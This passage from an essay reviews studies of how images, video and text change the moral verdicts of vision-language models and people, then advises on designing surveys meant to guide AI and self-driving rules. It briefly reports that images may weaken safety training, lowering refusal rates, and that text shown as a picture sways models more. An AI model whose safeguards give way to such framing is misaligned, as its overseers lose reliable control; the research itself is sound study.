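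*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, published in March 2026, tests that assumption. The researchers used six vision-language models, which accept both images and text: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash, LLaMA-3.2-90B, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, and two sizes of Qwen3-VL (8B and 32B). Their software generated about 84,000 variations on 23 dilemmas, including the trolley, footbridge and lifeboat cases, and drew each one in the style of a simple video game. Each model answered in three conditions.

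| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Text | A short written description of the dilemma |
| Caption | Its own description of the picture, and its own transcription of the words in the picture |
| Image | The picture, which contained both the scene and the written dilemma |

The models could answer only yes or no. In the image condition, the picture also contained the words, so it was more like a Moral Machine screen with the description open than one with icons alone.

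### Less attention to the number of lives

In nine of the dilemmas, the researchers varied the ratio of people an act would save to people it would kill, from 1:10 to 10:1. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time at the lowest ratio and 60% at the highest. With images, it acted 30% to 35% of the time at every ratio.

LLaVA-v1.6-34B changed in a different way, acting about 10% of the time with text and nearly always with images. The researchers call this the most extreme case of visual distraction, but their analysis shows that LLaVA's choices had hardly varied with the ratio in text either, so there was little sensitivity to numbers for images to reduce.

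The effect varied by model. Gemini-2.5-flash responded to the number of lives about as strongly with images as with text, and the larger Qwen3-VL was more consistent than the smaller one.

### Other changes in the models' answers

The researchers also tested whether a model was less likely to act when the act used someone's death as a means, or when the decision-maker stood to gain. The table gives some of the effects in log-odds, the scale Sütfeld and colleagues used. A negative number means the feature made the model less likely to act.

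| Model | Feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | Harm as a means | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Harm as a means | Not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | Benefit to the decision-maker | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

These changes are smaller than the ones for numbers. If LLaMA would otherwise act half the time, it would act about 40% of the time in text and about 51% with images when the harm is used as a means. From the same starting point, LLaVA would act 46% of the time in text and 61% with images when the decision-maker benefits.

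Nearly all of the models' preferences between groups of victims also shrank towards zero with images. The models had generally favoured humans over animals, the young over the old and civilians over criminals when the dilemmas were given as text.

A further analysis of the trolley case seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers estimated each factor's share of the total influence on a model's answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share for the number of lives fell from about 22% with captions to less than 5% with images, while the share for the characters' race, gender and profession rose from 58% to 95%. The researchers conclude that images amplify demographic bias. But the characters' share can rise just because other factors matter less. Suppose the characters contribute 58 units, the number of lives 22 and a general tendency to act 20. If the last two fell to 1.5 units each, the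 characters' share would rise to 95% without any change in their own effect.

One piece of evidence for the claim that images bypass safety training is a small drop in how often Gemini-2.5-flash refused to answer. Its refusal rate fell from 1.06% with text to 0.51% with images in one set of dilemmas, and from 0.55% to 0.06% in another. These are large relative drops, but the model already answered about 99% of the written dilemmas, and the researchers had turned down its adjustable safety filters.

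### Failing to see or answering differently

A model might answer differently when shown a picture because it misreads the picture, or because it uses the same facts differently. The caption condition helps to separate these causes. If a model mistakes two people for five, its caption will probably contain the same mistake, and its answers to both the caption and the image should differ from its answers to the text. If only its answers to the image differ, it extracted the facts but used them differently. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study how AI agents respond to faces and gestures.

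In the dilemmas about numbers, most models answered captions much as they answered text, so misreading probably doesn't explain why they stopped responding to the ratio. Every model could also transcribe the words in those pictures with at least 95% similarity to the original. The evidence is less clear for harm as a means. LLaMA's effect moved by 0.48 in total, and 0.18 of that appeared with captions. More than a third of the change therefore came from something other than answering directly from an image, such as the caption's greater length or errors in it.

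Misreading is harder to rule out in the trolley dilemmas that varied numbers and characters together. Similarity there was only 67% for GPT-4o-mini and 84% for LLaMA, partly because these figures count refusals to transcribe as failures. The simple misreading formula for people also can't correct the results, because a model that can't make out a number may default to yes or to no instead of guessing evenly between them.

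Models in the caption condition also had to describe the consequences and the moral conflict before answering, whereas those in the image condition had to answer yes or no immediately. This chance to work through the dilemma could explain some of the gap between the caption and image results. Researchers could measure how much by having models write the same description while the image is still available, and then answer.

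It is also unclear whether the scene or the words in the picture changed the answers. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found that turning words into an image can be enough to change a model's answers. They asked 13 models factual questions and gave them a passage that contradicted what the model would otherwise answer, either as text or as a picture of the text. On one of two sets of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the passage 2.5 times as often when it came as a picture, and GPT-5.4 about 1.4 times as often. GPT-4o followed pictures more often on one set and text more often on the other. These weren't moral questions, but the result suggests a useful fourth condition for moral dilemmas: a picture of the written dilemma with no scene. If that changed the answers as much as the full picture did, the scene wouldn't be what distracted the models.

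Replacing words with pictures of what they name can also cause ordinary errors. In *TokenSwap* (2026), swapping words for matching images lowered every model's accuracy, by 13.5 percentage points with one image and around 20 with more.

### A dilemma from a video game

In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a written dilemma with a much richer version of it, using material from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which players control androids. In the written version, the model takes the role of an android helping the police stop other androids that threaten human lives. A robotics expert has information that could prevent further harm, but will share it only if the model shoots his android assistant. In the game version, the model also received screenshots, the characters' dialogue and its own notes on earlier events in the chapter.

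Nine of the 12 models shot the assistant significantly less often in the game version. Li and colleagues used a lenient 10% significance threshold, but all nine differences are also significant at the usual 5%, and six remain significant after a strict correction for making 12 comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini went from always shooting to never shooting. The three models without a significant difference (GPT-4o mini and two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.7) shot less than 4% of the time in the written version, so their rates could not have fallen much.

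Because the story changed along with the images, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the images. Li and colleagues therefore added dialogue and images separately to the written version for seven of the models. The table shows how often each model shot the assistant, to the nearest percent.

| Model | Text only | With images | With dialogue | With both | Game version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
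| o3 | 87% | 40% | 64% | 18% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 77% | 14% | 27% | 31% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58% | 41% | 14% | 39% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 26% | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29% | 27% | 20% | 53% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Dialogue alone lowered the rate in every model, and in three of the seven it clearly lowered it more than images alone did. One reason may be that the dialogue contains new information. For example, one reason Mistral Small 3.2 gave for not shooting was that the android's human partner was uncomfortable and urging it to leave, which the short text doesn't mention.

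Li and colleagues suggest that images matter more for models that understand them better, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3. The results for o3 fit this, but the shooting rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fell almost to zero with dialogue alone. For the two Mistral models, adding images to the dialogue had the opposite effect and made them shoot far more often.

The arrangement of the images mattered too. The main experiment combined 16 screenshots into a single grid. Given both dialogue and images, Gemma shot the assistant 4.2% of the time with the grid and 90.7% with the same screenshots as separate, full-size images. For o3, the rate rose from 17.5% to 68.6%. A result from one arrangement therefore doesn't establish the effect of images in general.

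Changing the wording had effects of a similar size. Li and colleagues rewrote all five versions in the third person, asking the models which option they preferred for an android in that situation. Thirteen of the 35 comparisons between first and third person stayed significant after a correction for multiple tests. The third person made shooting more common in five of these and less common in eight. With text only, Gemma's rate of shooting rose from 38.1% to 91.5%, while o3's fell from 87.3% to 50.0%.

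The story may also have been in the models' training data, since walkthroughs of the game are easy to find online. When Li and colleagues changed the characters' names in the version with dialogue, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 0.6% to 13.6% and o3's fell from 64.2% to 48.3%. They found no consistent direction in these changes and concluded that memorisation of the game doesn't drive the results. But a model could still have recognised the scene from the rest of the dialogue.

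### Images that people use and models ignore

Models can also give too little weight to a picture. For *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how acceptable nearly 22,000 written actions were, each in the context of an image. In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky on its own, but less so with the picture, which shows an overheated person, a concerned adult and a public place in daylight. In about 82% of cases, people said the image had contributed to their judgment.

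The models often described the image in their explanations, but removing the image rarely changed their verdicts, even when the explanation seemed to depend on it. When people clearly preferred one of two actions shown with the same image, the models agreed with them only 53% to 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Different tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that images distract models. Park and colleagues gave the action as ordinary text, so a model could answer without using the picture. In the visual distraction experiments, everything the model needed was in the picture. Whether images have too much or too little influence may depend on whether the researchers put the words in the text prompt or in the picture.

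Text alone can also leave out much of what people respond to in a picture. In *Visual moral inference and communication*, Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) trained statistical models to predict people's ratings of the moral content of the 2,941 photographs that Crone and colleagues assembled. The best model that used only captions explained an average of 43% of the variation in the ratings. A model that used both captions and photographs explained 63%, and one that used only the photographs explained almost as much.

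The captions came from automatic software, so fuller descriptions might have closed some of the gap. These models also predicted people's ratings rather than giving their own verdicts. Still, the result suggests that comparing people who saw pictures with a model that read captions can mislead, because the captions may leave out what the people were reacting to.

### What carries over to people

A format effect in a model is not evidence of one in humans. The visual distraction paper interprets its results through dual-process theory, suggesting that images trigger something like fast intuition. But its main evidence is the models' answers, and the direction of the change doesn't fit the theory well. According to the theory, intuition makes people more reluctant to harm someone as a means of saving others, whereas images made LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini less reluctant. Images also nearly eliminated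 the models' preferences between groups, while people in the experiments by Sütfeld and colleagues protected children about as strongly in a virtual street as they did with labels.

Even if people answer icons and text alike, a model might answer them differently, so a developer has to test the model itself. One model's results may not hold for another either. Asking one model a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times than surveying a hundred people. In *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), GLM-4V-9B gave utilitarian answers to every ethical dilemma, while Phi-3.5-Vision gave egoist answers to every one.

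Researchers could use some of the same experimental methods with people, such as giving them captions, a picture of the text, or the same images in a different arrangement. Models have one advantage as subjects, because researchers can start afresh with each question, so the same model can answer a dilemma in both formats without its first answer influencing its second.

### Newer models

The two main comparisons of moral verdicts on text and pictures used only models released in 2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced a good deal since. No published study seems to have made this comparison with models released in 2026.

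Other results give conflicting hints about what such a study would find. The larger Qwen3-VL was more consistent than the smaller one, and *TokenSwap* reports a smaller loss of accuracy in models that reason before answering. But among the 13 models that Lee and colleagues tested on factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newer ones, showed the strongest tendency to follow a passage more often when it was a picture than when it was text.

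## Choosing a format for a survey meant to guide an AI system

Many developers who want an AI system to reflect people's moral views use surveys to learn what those views are. If a survey's format changes the answers, it can also change what the system does, as the ethicists' ratings of ordinary driving show.

### Breaking a minor rule to avoid a minor collision

Suppose a van is backing slowly out of a driveway, and a self-driving car can avoid bumping it at low speed only by crossing a solid line on an empty road. We can estimate what ethicists would think by comparing the drivers in the study by Cecchini and colleagues who broke a traffic rule and had no accident with those who obeyed the rule and had one.

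Among ethicists who read the stories, breaking the rule raised the average rating by 1.37 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and avoiding an accident raised it by 1.97. A driver who broke the rule to avoid an accident was therefore rated 3.34 points higher than one who obeyed it and had the accident. Among those who watched videos, breaking the rule lowered the rating by 1.66 points and avoiding an accident raised it by only 0.13, so the same driver was rated 1.53 points lower. A developer who relied on the text ratings would have the car cross the line, while one who relied on the video ratings would have it stay in its lane and accept the bump.

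These sums assume that the two effects simply add, and Cecchini and colleagues don't report a test of that. An accident might bother people more, for example, when the driver had also broken a rule. But this comparison doesn't depend much on the assumption. Call the average rating *a* for drivers who obeyed and had no accident, *b* for those who obeyed and had one, *c* for those who broke the rule and had no accident, and *d* for those who broke it and had one. If the four combinations count equally, subtracting the effect of obeying from the effect of avoiding an accident gives:

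(a + c − b − d)/2 − (a + b − c − d)/2 = c − b

That is the comparison we want, whether or not the effects add. The assumption that they add would matter for other predictions, such as the rating of a driver who broke the rule and crashed.

A bigger problem is that the stories weren't about this choice. The drivers were human, and breaking the rule didn't prevent the accident. Both groups might have rated a violation more favourably if it had prevented a collision, because running a red light to get to school lacks that justification.

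The same calculation for two other groups, whose ratings appeared earlier, shows that the answer doesn't depend on format alone.

| Group | Format | Rating of breaking the rule and avoiding an accident, compared with the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | Text | +3.34 |
| Ethicists | Video | −1.53 |
| Philosophers in the earlier study | Text | −1.65 |
| Students | Video on a 360-degree screen | −0.15 |

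Each of the ethicists' figures has a margin of error of about ±0.55 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between them. But the philosophers, who read much the same stories, agreed with the ethicists who watched videos. A developer therefore can't settle the matter just by trusting text.

### Which answers should count

When people's verdicts differ between formats, a developer could rely on the format closest to the real situation, rely on the one that gives people the best chance to reflect, or use only the verdicts that people give in both.

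Cecchini and colleagues favour realistic simulations. They argue that written stories leave out context, may arouse too little emotion and mean different things to different readers, whereas simulations keep the details and lose less in translation. They also point out that other road users will mostly judge a car's behaviour by watching it, which is a good reason to use video in a survey meant to predict how bystanders will react.

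What realism requires is less clear when the aim is to write a rule, because a passenger, a pedestrian and an official reading an accident report all encounter the same event differently. Gros and colleagues wanted the view of an impartial observer, so they chose animations over virtual reality, which would have put people in the position of the driver or a pedestrian. They cite the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. On this view, the most immersive format could be the wrong one even if it is the most lifelike.

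A realistic format can also show details that are irrelevant to a decision or unknown when it is made. The ethicists' videos showed bad drivers mistreating a child or a dog, which has nothing to do with whether a car may cross a solid line. They also showed whether an accident happened, but a car has to act on an estimate of the risk before the outcome is known. A sentence giving a 20% chance of a bump would be closer to the car's situation than a film of the bump.

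Researchers could test the case for realism with a harmless manoeuvre. One group would watch a real car cross a solid line on a test track to avoid a slow-moving dummy vehicle, a second would watch a film of it, and a third would read a description. If the film group's ratings were closer to the track group's than the readers' ratings were, that would support using film to predict bystanders' reactions, but it wouldn't show that those reactions should determine the rule.

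The argument for reflection is that programmers decide in advance, so a survey should put people in the programmer's position and give them time. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, observes that traffic law has never before required life-and-death decisions "in cold blood". The philosopher John Harris, whose criticisms Paulo and colleagues discuss, complains that the Moral Machine collected ill-informed preferences that people gave instantly, as if playing a computer game.

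Using text doesn't guarantee that people will reflect. The ethicists and philosophers who read the stories all had experience in moral reasoning, yet the two groups disagreed about breaking the rule. Paulo and colleagues also quote Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise makes moral judgments less sensitive to order and framing.

A better way to encourage reflection is to let people in every format revise their first answer after reading the main arguments on each side. If readers' and viewers' answers then moved closer together, the original gap probably came from something that one group had overlooked, and the revised answers would be a better guide. If the gap remained, reflection wouldn't have settled which format to trust. This method takes longer and costs more, and the wording of the arguments could push people toward one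 side.

The third position is to use only preferences that hold in both formats. Reading about a manoeuvre rather than watching it doesn't change whether it is right, so a preference that depends on the format is a poor basis for a rule. In the ethicists' ratings, the effect of the driver's character clearly holds in both formats, but the effects of rule-breaking and of the outcome don't.

This position therefore gives the developer no guidance on the solid line. Character is little help, because a self-driving car doesn't have one in the ordinary sense. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may see aggressiveness or kindness in how a car accelerates, brakes and behaves at intersections, but their study didn't test this.

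A preference can also appear in both formats and still be misleading. People favoured women over men both with icons and in written forced choices, yet nearly everyone chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it. A real preference may also appear in only one format because the other doesn't show the relevant difference clearly, for example when icons are too small.

Comparing formats is therefore more useful for detecting unreliable answers than for defining what people really think. If the formats agree, the developer doesn't have to choose between them. If they disagree, the developer should look for a reason to discount one, such as people misreading the picture or lacking a fact they needed. If there is no such reason, neither answer should count as the public's view.

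### Whether public preferences should count at all

Some critics think a survey is not a proper basis for these decisions, whatever its format. Harris argues that majorities can be wrong, and compares the Moral Machine to trying to find out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer.

Germany relied on experts instead. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, car-company executives, a consumer representative and a Catholic bishop. Its rules strictly prohibit any distinction based on personal features, such as age or gender, in an unavoidable accident. A government that follows that rule can't allow cars to favor children over adults, even if 90% of survey respondents support it, and whether the survey used icons, text or virtual reality.

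According to Kirchmair, the commission's rules formed the basis of Germany's 2021 law on self-driving cars. Kirchmair thinks the law, not manufacturers or car owners, must settle these dilemmas, and warns that simply asking lay people for the right answer could be misleading.

Kirchmair also co-wrote Paulo and colleagues' reply to Harris, which defends a more limited role for surveys. They argue that in a democracy, the public's preferences can inform new laws without dictating them, as long as those laws respect constitutional rights. They accept that lawmakers need some way to dismiss a majority's wish to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons. But they point out that moral philosophers can be wrong too, and that some theories of justice treat people's everyday beliefs as evidence.

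The commission's own report shows where a survey might help. The commission allows general programming to reduce the number of injuries, reasoning that nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be and everyone's risk falls. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they are. Yet it refuses to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others. When several people are already in imminent danger, the commission thinks saving as many as possible seems reasonable, but its members couldn't fully agree and called for more research. Paulo and colleagues quote Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, who regrets that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

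The vaccination argument also affects the choice of format, because it depends on whether people would accept a rule before they know who will benefit and who will be harmed. A picture of a particular child and adult makes that position hard to imagine, because the picture already identifies the victims. A written question about risks to all road users suits the argument better. Someone who rejects the argument and thinks the people actually in danger are what matters has less reason to prefer the written question.

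Consulting experts doesn't remove format effects, since the participants whose ratings reversed between text and video were ethicists. The commission also reasoned from written examples, including a car on a hillside road that must either go over a cliff or endanger children. None of its 20 rules covers whether to cross a solid line or accept a minor bump, so a regulator would still have to decide that some other way.

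### How current projects ask their questions

Recent projects that gather public views on AI mostly ask about chatbots or AI in general, not about accidents. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the most detailed account, describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants each read 5 to 20 prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four written responses, explained their ranking and scored criteria for a good response.

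OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and it agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and an automated system proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI decided which to adopt in an internal review, and it rejected or postponed some. The public therefore influenced the policy, but the company kept a good deal of discretion. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate enough.

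For a chatbot, a text survey is already close to the real situation, because most users read its answers. But OpenAI's participants compared four responses to the same prompt, while a user normally sees only one. Caviola and colleagues found that rating two versions together changed people's answers, and comparing responses could have a similar effect. Someone might find a cautious response acceptable alone but rank it below a franker one. A simple test would be to have some people rate single responses and others rank all four. OpenAI doesn't mention any such comparison in its account.

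OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed both model behaviour and proposed rules.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs international surveys called Global Dialogues and has published participants' own statements with the number of people who agreed. In one example from Agnew, the project's research director, 45 participants agreed that "the AI was able to give the feedback I expected". The eighth dialogue was about the wealth that AI creates. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* argues that deliberative public input should shape policies on sharing that wealth, which puts the project closer to the case for reflection than to the case for realism.

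Other surveys measure broad attitudes in many countries. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes a 2026 poll on awareness of AI, its use and attitudes towards it in more than 140 countries. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* collected most of its answers by telephone but also used web panels in Germany and the United States. Mixing the two methods was reasonable for short questions about attitudes, but in a survey of moral dilemmas it would make differences between countries hard to separate from differences between hearing a case and reading it. It is unclear whether any of these other projects has tested the effect of format.

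### Fixing the decision and the type of question

Before choosing a format, researchers should write down which decision the survey will inform and who will make it. A manufacturer deciding how to program a car needs different information than a city that wants to predict complaints.

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults a written dilemma with an illustration. In the dilemma, a runaway train will kill the four miners on board unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Participants judged a repairman, a repair robot, a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers themselves.

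| Whose decision people judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Support for diverting the train was 13.4 points lower when people judged the engineers' decision than when they judged a robot with no mention of engineers (p = 0.001). The differences between the engineers and the repairman were smaller and less certain. Still, a company that asked what a robot should do could overestimate support for programming it that way. Everyone saw text with an illustration, so the experiment can't show whether the gap depends on format.

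Some participants also gave different answers to the two questions in the table. Of the 1,002, 89 thought that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway. A regulator deciding what to allow should therefore ask what is permissible, while an engineer choosing a default should ask what the car should do.

The answers to a precise question may be of little use for any decision other than the one it was written for. Before running the survey, researchers can check that it is worthwhile by writing down what the decision-maker would do after each possible result. If the action would always be the same, perhaps because the law already settles the matter, the survey would not affect the decision.

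The next choice is whether to ask about a single case or a general rule. Software applies the same instructions to every similar situation, which favours asking about rules. But rules are abstract, and people may approve one without noticing what it would require. Cases are easier to understand and illustrate, though someone then has to infer a rule from the answers. OpenAI inferred rules this way and admits that it is "not an exact science". It also didn't check its final proposals with participants.

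Researchers can combine questions about cases and rules by asking about several cases, showing people the rule that best fits their answers and asking whether they accept it. For the solid line, the cases might include an empty road, a road with an oncoming car in the distance and a road with a cyclist nearby. The rule might be that a car may cross the line if nobody is close enough to be in danger. This makes the survey longer. If many people reject the rule that fits their answers, the researchers shouldn't use those answers to justify it. They may object to having any fixed rule, which Chen and Xie suggest as one explanation for their results.

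### Writing and testing matched versions

To produce matched versions, the writer and the illustrator should both work from the same list of facts, not from a finished story or picture. For the solid-line case, the list would include the car's speed, the chance and severity of a collision, whether the road is empty, the relevant law, and what happens under each option.

The simplest pair of formats is usually a drawing and a paragraph of text. Animation is worth the extra expense if the decision depends on movement, such as how sharply the car swerves. But animating a dilemma usually changes other things too, and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only the combined effect. If a survey uses animation, the drawing should therefore be a still frame from it.

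Matching the picture and the text makes both less natural. The text becomes longer than most people would write, and the picture may need a caption because a drawing can't show a 20% risk. Researchers who want to know how people respond to a typical news photograph or short question have to accept some mismatch and describe their result as the combined effect of format and content.

A simple way to check that the picture and text versions match is to show a few people only the picture and a few others only the text, then ask them all to write down what is happening. If one group keeps mentioning something the other leaves out, such as a child on the pavement, the versions don't match.

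The pilot should then test recognition and comprehension in every language and on every device that the survey will use. Lau and Nugroho warn that a question about AI may be easy to understand in one country and confusing in another. Pictures don't remove this problem, since road markings and signals also differ between countries. To test recognition, researchers might ask whether the line is solid, and to test comprehension, they might ask what will happen if the car stays in its lane and if it crosses the line.

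Pilots are cheap compared with a full survey, but small ones give only a rough estimate. If 95 of 100 people recognise the solid line, the true share could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Researchers should set a passing score in advance and redesign any version that falls short. If both versions pass but one scores much higher, some of the difference in verdicts may still come from misunderstanding.

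### Assigning formats and offering an impartial option

In the main survey, a computer should assign each person to a format at random, separately within each country and type of device. Letting people choose their format may keep more of them interested, but it makes the groups hard to compare. Using pictures online and reading the questions aloud by telephone also makes the groups hard to compare.

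Splitting the sample leaves fewer answers in each format, and detecting small differences already takes a large survey. But the split doesn't have to be equal. Researchers who expect to rely mainly on text could assign three-quarters of people to text and a quarter to pictures. The margin of error for the difference between formats would be only about 15% larger than with an equal split. If noticeably more people abandon the survey in one format, that is a sign that this step has failed.

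Both formats also need the same impartial option. In a dilemma between a man and a woman, this option should state what the car would do and make clear that someone will still die. The solid-line case has no groups to treat equally, so the equivalent option is that either action is acceptable.

Paulo and colleagues raise the possibility that people would rather delegate the choice, for instance to experts, than make it themselves. A separate option to delegate would keep these respondents from choosing the impartial answer just to avoid the question.

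People who choose the impartial option don't reveal which way they lean. Researchers can ask them a follow-up question with only two answers, as long as they report those answers separately. Researchers can also add a comment box to check whether people understand the impartial option as intended. If people say they chose it because everyone would survive, the wording has failed, even if the option was popular.

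### Reporting the results and handling disagreement

Combining the formats to get a single figure with a smaller margin of error can be a mistake, because that figure may describe neither group of respondents. Across both formats, obeying the rule raised the ethicists' average rating by 0.14 points and avoiding an accident raised it by 1.05. Taken together, the ethicists therefore favoured breaking the rule to avoid an accident by 0.91 points, but the readers favoured it by 3.34 and the viewers opposed it by 1.53.

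The combined figure also depends on how many people see each format. If three-quarters of people read text, the overall result would be about 2.1 points in favour of breaking the rule. If three-quarters watched video, it would be about 0.3 points against. A researcher could therefore reverse the recommendation just by changing the split. Reporting each format separately prevents this, though it makes the summary longer and the margins of error larger. A survey should do this instead of giving a single headline result whenever a different split would change that result.

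Finally, researchers should decide what to do if the formats disagree, and they should do so before seeing any answers. A regulator might adopt a plan like the one below for the solid line. A difference of less than 0.5 points on the ten-point scale counts as too small to matter, and "clearly" means that the whole confidence interval lies beyond that margin.

| Result | What the regulator does |
|---|---|
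| Both formats clearly favour crossing the line | Counts public opinion as a reason to allow it |
| Both clearly oppose it | Counts public opinion as a reason to forbid it |
| Both show a difference too small to matter | Decides on other grounds, such as safety data |
| The formats clearly point in opposite directions | Keeps the existing rule and investigates the cause |
| Anything else | Collects more answers or improves the materials before relying on the result |

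The ethicists' ratings would fall in the fourth row. The regulator might then repeat the text version with new participants, or add a group who read a full account of the video. Keeping the existing rule will allow some avoidable bumps, so it isn't a neutral choice. If accidents were more serious, a regulator might prefer a default that reduces injuries while the research continues.

Such a plan can be expensive to follow, because the regulator may have to set aside a survey that has already been paid for. Researchers can make the plan harder to abandon by publishing it in advance, as Chen and Xie did with their main analyses. Without a published plan, a researcher who gets different results from the two formats can always find a reason to prefer one, since the video is more realistic and the text seems better suited to reflection.
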